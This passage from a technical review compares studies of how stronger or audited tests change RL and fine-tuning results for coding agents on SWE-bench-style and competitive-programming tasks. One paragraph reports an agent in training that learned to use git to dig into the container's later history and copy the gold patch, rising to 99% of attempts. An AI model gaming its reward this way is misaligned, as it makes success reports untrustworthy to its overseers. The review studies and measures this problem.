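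These figures describe unchecked drafts and a judge's opinion of them. Repairs can succeed much more often when someone runs every test on both the gold patch and the wrong one. Rajan later required each test to pass on the gold patch and fail on the wrong one, and obtained such tests for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith's fine-tuning runs and for all nine in the sample from Open-SWE-Traces.

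### When a stronger test rejects correct patches

A test can meet both of Rajan's conditions and still reject a correct patch. In the year-parser example, the gold patch passes a test on "99 " because it ignores the space, and Patch B fails. But if Patch A doesn't ignore spaces either, it would also fail, even though it does everything the issue asks. The new test would then remove a false pass but create a false fail. A test on "05" rejects Patch B without rejecting Patch A.

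*SWE-ABS* gives an example from Astropy, where an issue reported a misleading error message. GPT-5 first wrote a test that compared the whole message with the gold patch's wording. After reviewing the test, it changed it to check only that the message named the right columns and contained "expected", "found" and "first column". The revised test is fairer, but it would still reject a clear message that used other words. An agent that edits the old message would probably keep the required words, since they were already there.

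This automatic review missed many cases. The researchers inspected the new tests by hand and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks still required details specific to the gold patch. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.78% rejection rate. Excluding those tasks reduces the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, or about 15% of the patches. The study of AI code reviewers described earlier also found correct patches that failed the strengthened tests, so the rejection rate probably still includes some false fails.

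It isn't always clear whether a detail is incidental. To resolve one Django issue, a patch has to pass a database password through an environment variable, which must be a string. The gold patch converts the password to a string, but 25 agents' patches don't, and they fail a new test that uses a number as the password. SWE-ABS counts these patches as wrong because the command can't accept a number. But its summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so a developer could reasonably call the conversion an extra precaution.

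Suppose stronger tests cut the share of wrong patches that pass from 25% to 5%, but also cut the share of correct patches that pass from 95% to 75%. If half of all patches are correct, the share of passing patches that are correct rises from 79% to 94%. That could help fine-tuning, where developers need reliable examples and can do without some of the correct ones. The benefit for reinforcement learning is less clear, because $J$, the gap between the two pass rates, stays at 0.70 and training now pushes the policy away from a quarter of its correct patches. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, systematic false passes did more damage than false fails, so the stronger tests might still be worthwhile, unless they required something the policy had no way of guessing.

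Developers can sometimes avoid the trade-off by changing the issue instead of the test. When an original SWE-Gym test required something the issue didn't mention, Zhang and colleagues tried adding the missing requirement to the issue. Two models checked that the addition didn't give away the solution, and the task then had to pass the audit again. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs succeeded, but on the repaired tasks the untrained model passed about two more of its eight tries on average. On one task from the Python library Moto, adding one sentence raised the number of passes from zero to seven. In the year parser example, telling developers in the issue to ignore spaces would make a test on "99 " fair, and Patch A would then be incomplete.

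## How much do cleaner labels or stronger tests improve the trained agent?

For agents that work on repositories, the measured gains are about two to four percentage points on held-out benchmarks. The best-replicated gain comes from dealing with correct patches that fail the tests, rather than wrong patches that pass them. Two studies strengthened the tests of real repository tasks and trained agents on them. One found a gain of more than three points, but from a single run with each version of the tests. The other found no detectable change across three runs.

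### The same tasks with original and strengthened tests

Liu and colleagues started from the 5,351 tasks on which a wrong patch had earned full reward. An agent based on Qwen3.8-27B read each task's issue and gold patch, then edited the tests so they would reject shortcuts. It could add a check only if the check followed from the issue or the project's established behaviour. The edited tests had to pass on the gold patch and fail on the old code. The agent produced usable tests for 4,889 tasks.

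One of these tasks comes from doccmd, a tool that runs commands on the code blocks in documentation files. The patch must make it search directories as well as single files. A patch that looked only for files ending in ".md" or ".rst" earned full reward, even though users can configure other endings. The new tests include a custom ending, so that patch fails. In another task, a test used `assertTrue(len(acls), 1)`, apparently to check for exactly one entry. Python treats the second argument as an error message, so the test accepted any non-empty list. The agent replaced it with a comparison against the exact expected list.

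Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on these 4,889 tasks twice, once with the original tests and once with the strengthened ones, and changed nothing else. They scored both agents on 483 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with four attempts per task. The agent trained on strengthened tests scored higher at every checkpoint they compared. At step 200 it resolved 59.1% of tasks, while the best score of the agent trained on the original tests was 55.5% through step 350.

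A gap of 3.6 points is about 17 of the 483 tasks. Elsewhere in the study, repeated runs of the same recipe differed by about 2 points, so this gap is larger than that variation. But each version ran only once, and a run that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead, so leading at every checkpoint is weaker evidence than it may seem.

The agent trained with the strengthened tests was better, but it appeared to have mastered fewer tasks. In this setup, a task counts as mastered and permanently leaves the training pool once all eight attempts in a group pass. By step 250, 40.9% of tasks had left the pool under the original tests, compared with 29.0% under the strengthened ones. Liu and colleagues treat this gap as an estimate of how much of the mastery measured under the original tests was false. The estimate is loose because the two agents developed differently and some of the new tests may reject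 correct patches.

Stronger tests also keep more tasks useful for training. If all eight attempts at the year-parser task produce Patch B, which turns "05" into 1905, they all pass the original test, so the task gives no learning signal and leaves the pool. With a test on "05", the task stays in the pool until the policy reliably finds a correct patch. Part of the gain could therefore come from having more tasks left to learn from late in the run.

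Liu and colleagues checked every set of tests on the old code and the gold patch, but they did not confirm that the new tests reject wrong patches on all of these tasks. They added a check against a known shortcut only after the training runs, and applied it to 20 tasks. On 114 tasks, the agent had written new tests that never became part of the reward.

### New tests on a quarter of the tasks

Zhang and colleagues strengthened fewer tests on a smaller set of tasks. They started with 512 SWE-Gym tasks that had passed their audit for false fails. In a second version of this set, 143 of the tasks also had new tests, built from the scripts that had exposed wrong patches. They trained three Qwen3.5-9B agents on each version for 80 steps, using the same three seeds and task order.

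They chose each run's best checkpoint using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, then scored it on 397 other tasks from it and on 638 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that includes languages other than Python. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of pass@1 over three runs. It includes two further training sets that are relevant to false fails.

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
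|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2 ± 2.1% | 53.5 ± 2.1% |
| Original tasks, without those the model never solved | 61.3 ± 2.1% | 51.4 ± 3.0% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6 ± 1.1% | 56.2 ± 1.3% |
| Audited tasks with new tests | 62.6 ± 1.0% | 57.3 ± 3.7% |

The new tests lowered the score by 0.1 points on Verified and raised it by 1.1 on Pro. The gain on Pro depends on a single run that scored 61.6%. The other two runs with new tests averaged slightly less than their counterparts without them.

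The training rewards seem to show a much larger effect. On the 143 tasks with new tests, rewards were about 13 points lower for agents trained with those tests than for agents trained without them. Stricter tests give lower rewards for the same patches, but the policy may also have changed in response to them. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues regraded patches from the agents that had never trained on the new tests, this time using those tests.

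Let $R$ be the average reward of these agents under the original tests, and $a$ the share of their passing patches that the new tests accept. An agent that trained on the new tests but learned nothing from them would earn $aR$. If it actually earns $R_{\text{new}}$, then

$$\text{change due to learning} = R_{\text{new}} - aR$$

In the two runs that Zhang and colleagues analysed, agents trained on the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than agents trained on the original tests would have. Re-grading alone lowered the reward by 13.2 and 14.5 points, because the new tests reject some patches that the original tests accept. For example, if 72% of attempts pass the original tests and the new tests reject 19% of those, the reward falls from 72% to about 58% even though the agent writes the same patches.

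The re-graded patches were a fair sample for this purpose. Zhang and colleagues split the passing patches from training in half, used one half to discard new tests that rejected apparently correct patches, and re-graded only the other half. Using the same patches for both steps would have made the tests look more lenient than they are.

The share of passing patches that the new tests rejected stayed at about 19% throughout the original training. Deliberate exploitation, however, became much more common in Liu and colleagues' environment, where the task containers originally held the project's later history, including the commit with the gold patch. In a run with Qwen3.5-9B, the share of attempts that used a git command to look into this history rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% at step 200. Stronger tests would not have stopped this, because a copied gold patch is correct. Liu and colleagues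 stopped it by deleting the later history from the containers.

### Why the two results differ

The two results may be compatible, because the studies chose their tasks differently. Liu and colleagues used only tasks whose tests were known to accept a wrong patch, and strengthened the tests on all of them. Zhang and colleagues started from tasks that had passed an audit for tests that reject correct patches, and strengthened the tests on 28% of them. If strengthening the tests on every task adds 3.6 points and the benefit grows in proportion to the number of tasks strengthened, doing so on 28% would add about 1 point, which is too little to detect reliably with three seeds.

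Most false passes also kept earning rewards in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Their sample of 300 passing patches from training contained 87 confirmed false passes, and the new tests caught about 22 of them. About 45 others were on tasks without new tests, so the tests caught only about half of the confirmed false passes on the tasks that had them. Catching those 22 removes the reward from about 7% of the passing patches in the sample.

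The agents also had few chances to learn from the new tests. Each run covered 1,280 groups of attempts, and about 360 of those were on tasks with new tests. If Liu and colleagues' paired runs used the same batch size as their main runs, their agent had learned from about 3,200 such groups by step 200.

The two studies' tests also catch different kinds of mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' tests detect regressions but miss incomplete fixes. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, about 78% of the added tests fail on the old code, which means that these tests check the change the issue asked for. Training on many such tests could plausibly teach a policy to handle the whole request and not just the reported case, which would help on new projects. Learning not to break one function in pandas would probably help much less elsewhere. Neither study tested this explanation.

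Chance could also account for some of the disagreement. The spread between Zhang and colleagues' runs implies an uncertainty of about 2.4 points either way on Verified, so that result is hard to reconcile with a gain of 3.6 points from their new tests. On Pro, the uncertainty is about 6 points either way, so the result rules out very little. Liu and colleagues ran each version only once, so their comparison has no spread from which to estimate uncertainty. The models also differed in size, with 4 billion parameters in one study and 9 billion in the other.

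Both studies graded the finished agents with the benchmarks' original tests, which accept false passes as well as correct patches. Zhang and colleagues' agents could therefore have replaced some false passes with correct patches without changing their scores. Liu and colleagues' gain must have come from tasks on which the other agent failed even the original tests, so it reflects greater ordinary ability and doesn't show whether the agent also wrote fewer false passes. Grading both pairs of agents with strengthened tests, such as those from *SWE-ABS*, would show this, but neither study did so.

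### Removing tasks that reject correct patches

The most reliable gain in either study came from avoiding tasks whose tests reject correct patches, an intervention that did not address false passes. Zhang and colleagues compared their audited tasks with 512 original SWE-Gym tasks of about the same difficulty. In the original set, 142 tasks had tests that rejected correct patches, and no change to the issue had fixed the problem. The audited set had no such tasks, and agents trained on it scored 2.4 points higher on Verified and 2.7 higher on Pro.

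The three agents trained on audited tasks gained 5.1, 2.8 and 4.0 points over the base model, averaged over the two benchmarks. The three trained on the original tasks gained 0.4, 2.3 and 1.5. If the two sets of tasks were equally good, all three audited runs would beat all three original runs only 1 time in 20. The audited tasks keep an advantage of at least 1.4 points on each benchmark when any one run is left out.

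The audited agents achieved this even though their tests still accepted many wrong patches. So an agent can improve by training with such tests, and removing the false fails helped it improve further. Zhang and colleagues dealt with the false fails far more thoroughly than with the false passes, so this result doesn't show that false fails are more harmful.

One of the tasks they removed shows how a false fail can mislead training. The task, from a pandas issue, is to warn users who pass JSON text directly to a function. The issue doesn't specify the wording of the warning, but the hidden test requires the developers' exact sentences. In one group of eight attempts, every patch added a warning. Two used the developers' wording and passed, perhaps because the model had memorized it from the released library, while four others failed only on the wording. Zhang and colleagues used a variant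 of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the two passing patches had an advantage of +0.75 and the other six had −0.25. Training therefore discouraged the four patches that failed only on the wording.

One task comes from Moto, a Python library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing. The issue is a request to split one function's results into pages, but the hidden tests require the same change in a second function that the issue doesn't mention. Of 40 attempts during training, 30 failed only the test for the second function. Only one attempt changed both functions, and it was the only one to earn a reward.

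A common shortcut is to drop the tasks that a model never solves, since many of them have faulty tests. Zhang and colleagues tried this by replacing the 77 never-solved tasks with tasks that the model sometimes solved. Agents trained on the new set scored 1.1 points higher on Verified and 2.1 points lower on Pro than agents trained on the original set. One bad run explains much of the loss on Pro, but the results show no sign of the gain that the audit produced.

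Dropping the tasks that the model never solves did so little because those tasks rarely change the policy anyway. In the original set, 57 of the 142 faulty tasks were never solved, and they supplied only 0.9% of the groups with mixed rewards. The other 85 faulty tasks, which all remain after the never-solved tasks are dropped, supplied 19.5%. To check whether the groups from these 85 tasks were misleading the policy, Zhang and colleagues disabled the faulty checks on 20 of the tasks and regraded the failed attempts, about 30% of which then passed.

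The damage appeared late in training. On the 100 tasks used for choosing checkpoints, agents trained on original tasks and agents trained on audited tasks differed little after 30 or 40 steps. The agents trained on original tasks peaked at 52.5% after 30 steps and fell to 48.0% by step 80, close to the base model's 46.8%, while those trained on audited tasks ended at 53.0%.

The audited tasks may have been better for two reasons, which Zhang and colleagues say their runs cannot separate. The audit removed misleading rewards, and it also replaced impossible tasks with difficult ones that a correct patch could pass. Those difficult tasks supplied 6.9% of the mixed-reward groups, compared with 2.6% for the never-solved tasks in the original set. Only 42 of the 512 tasks had a repaired issue, so the comparison mainly measures the effect of replacing faulty tasks with better ones.

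### Filtering whole tasks

Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of selecting tasks without changing their tests. Their audit accepted 7,500 of the 17,861 tasks that had passed the usual check, after adding missing requirements to 1,233 of the issues. They trained one agent on the accepted tasks and another on 7,500 tasks, mostly rejected ones, from the same collections in the same proportions. The first agent scored higher on Verified at all five checkpoints they compared.

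A developer filtering an ordinary collection would gain less than this comparison suggests, because more than nine in ten tasks in the second set had failed the audit, compared with fewer than six in ten in the full pool. The comparison also can't show which kind of error made the trained agent worse. Of the tasks the audit rejected, about 52% had tests that accepted a wrong patch and 30% had tests that rejected a correct one. Most of the others had tests that checked something unrelated, or a gold patch that did not fully fix the issue.

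The agent trained on accepted tasks also mastered its tasks faster, reaching 35.3% by step 250 compared with 23.8%. In contrast, when Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests, the better agent had mastered fewer tasks. A high or low training reward is therefore not enough to tell which set of tasks is better. Zhang and colleagues reached the same conclusion. Their highest training reward came from the set that excluded never-solved tasks, yet training on that set brought no average gain over the original tasks.

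In Liu and colleagues' longer runs, careful task selection added at most 3 points to an already good training recipe. They first trained Qwen3.5-4B on 3,606 R2E-Gym tasks with the original issues and tests, which raised its score on Verified from 47.4% to 62.0%. With the 7,500 accepted tasks, the same model reached 65.0%. Most of the improvement was therefore possible without repairing any tasks, and the last 3 points may partly reflect the larger and more varied set. On the first version of Pro, which they did not use to choose checkpoints, the two agents tied at 38.3%. On the second version, the agent trained on accepted tasks scored slightly lower, at 59.7% compared with 60.5%.

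In their conclusion, Liu and colleagues credit test strengthening for part of the 65.0%, but that run did not use the strengthened tests. A later run with Qwen3.5-9B included them, along with the 7,500 accepted tasks, and reached 65.7% on Verified, compared with 63.8% in an earlier run without them. Liu and colleagues changed two other training settings at the same time, so they don't attribute the difference to the tests.

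In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team used its task-quality judge to remove tasks with unclear instructions or tests that did not match them. The team then trained an internal Qwen-Turbo model with and without this filter. The filter improved results on SWE-bench Pro and on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. The team presents these results as training curves and does not state the size of the gains.

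The filter removed tasks with either kind of test error as well as tasks with vague instructions, so this result does not isolate the effect of false passes either. The judge also rejected a larger share of the tasks the model never solved than of other tasks. Some of the gain could therefore come from spending fewer attempts on tasks that yield no reward, although removing such tasks did not help on average in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

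### Competitive programming

In competitive programming, a program reads an input and prints an answer. The problem statement defines which answers are correct and usually sets time and memory limits, so a test is unlikely to require something the statement leaves out, such as the exact wording of a warning. But contest websites rarely publish their tests, so developers have to make their own for training. These tests often miss unusual cases or use inputs too small to expose a slow program.

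*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to describe plausible but flawed solutions to each problem, such as trying every possibility in turn. The model then wrote programs to generate inputs on which those solutions would fail or run out of time. Human-written solutions supplied the expected answers, and the researchers kept the tests only if two of these solutions agreed on more than 90% of the inputs.

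They compared these tests with the ones in TACO, an earlier collection whose test inputs a language model had written directly. They ran both sets on programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and checked the results against official tests or the contest websites' own verdicts. Of the programs that passed TACO's tests, 61% were correct, compared with 79% for the new tests. On the hardest problems, 18% were correct with TACO's tests and 56% with the new ones. The new tests also accepted 92% of the correct programs, while TACO's accepted 79%.

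He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on about 5,000 problems, once with each set of tests. They evaluated the trained models on 105 problems from LiveCodeBench, which has its own tests. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned the same model on its own solutions to 4,989 problems, using three training sets with one solution per problem. The first set contained solutions that passed the new tests, the second contained solutions that failed them, and the third contained solutions chosen at random. In the table, pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes.

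| Training of Qwen3-4B | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with the new tests | 39.4% | 64.8% |
| Fine-tuning on failing solutions | 34.0% | 54.9% |
| Fine-tuning on randomly chosen solutions | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuning on passing solutions | 36.0% | 60.0% |

The new tests raised pass@1 by 2.5 points and pass@10 by 7.6 points compared with TACO's. Out of 105 problems, that is fewer than three more solved for pass@1 and eight more for pass@10, from one training run with each set of tests. The pass@1 gain is much larger than the 0.2-point difference between weak and strong tests in the MBPP experiment. One likely reason is that TACO's tests made more errors of both kinds. The stronger MBPP tests also rejected some correct programs, which may have reduced their benefit.

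The fine-tuning results are weaker evidence about test quality, because He and colleagues used the same tests to sort all the solutions. Even replacing every passing solution with a failing one lowered pass@1 by only 2 points and pass@10 by about 5. If the harm is roughly proportional to the share of wrong examples, the few per cent in the SWE-smith fine-tuning runs would have a very small effect. However, fine-tuning on randomly chosen solutions gave a lower pass@1 than fine-tuning on failing ones, which is hard to explain except as noise. All three kinds of fine-tuning also left pass@1 lower than it was for the model before fine-tuning. And a solution that fails strong tests may teach the model different habits from one that passes weak tests by mistake.

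*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) replaced the tests in CodeContests, another widely used collection. Its developers had made most of the original tests by altering existing inputs, and the altered inputs often broke the rules of the problem. For example, a test might supply a graph with a loop when the problem statement rules out loops. A correct program that relies on that rule can then fail. Two agents create the replacement tests. One writes a program that generates inputs, and the other writes a program that reports any inputs that break the rules.

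The researchers compared the new tests with the old ones on 1.72 million labelled submissions from human contestants, and found that the main improvement was in the share of correct programs that passed. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the same problems with either the old or the new tests, using DAPO, a relative of GRPO. They report a "clear advantage" for the new tests during training. Because the new tests mostly corrected false fails, this result fits better with Zhang and colleagues' gain from audited tasks than with a benefit from removing false passes.

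The more recent *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) does attribute better training results to fewer false passes, in a comparison that includes both projects' tests.

### The comparisons side by side

Effects in this table are percentage-point differences in pass@1 unless marked otherwise. "Original tests" are the tests that come with the benchmark.

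| Intervention | Error targeted | Model | Runs per version | Effect | Graded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: stronger tests on all 4,889 tasks | False passes | Qwen3.5-4B | 1 | At least +3.6 at step 200 | Original tests of SWE-bench Verified |
| Zhang and colleagues: new tests on 143 of 512 tasks | False passes, regressions only | Qwen3.5-9B | 3 | −0.1 on Verified, +1.1 on Pro (not detectable) | Original tests of both benchmarks |
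| Zhang and colleagues: audited tasks instead of original ones | False fails | Qwen3.5-9B | 3 | +2.4 on Verified, +2.7 on Pro | Original tests of both benchmarks |
| Zhang and colleagues: dropping never-solved tasks | False fails, indirectly | Qwen3.5-9B | 3 | +1.1 on Verified, −2.1 on Pro | Original tests of both benchmarks |
| Liu and colleagues: accepted tasks instead of mostly rejected ones | Both, and faulty issues or gold patches | Qwen3.5-4B | 1 | Ahead at all five checkpoints | Original tests of SWE-bench Verified |
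| Qwen Team: tasks filtered by a judge | Both, and unclear instructions | Qwen-Turbo | – | Better on Pro and Multilingual, similar on Verified | Original tests of the three benchmarks |
| He and colleagues: new tests instead of TACO's | Both | Qwen3-4B | 1 | +2.5, and +7.6 in pass@10 | LiveCodeBench, 105 problems |
| He and colleagues: fine-tuning on passing instead of failing solutions | Wrong training examples | Qwen3-4B | 1 | +2.0, and +5.1 in pass@10 | LiveCodeBench, 105 problems |
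| *CodeContests+*: new tests instead of the old ones | Mostly false fails | A 32-billion-parameter model | 1 | "Clear advantage" | Progress during training |
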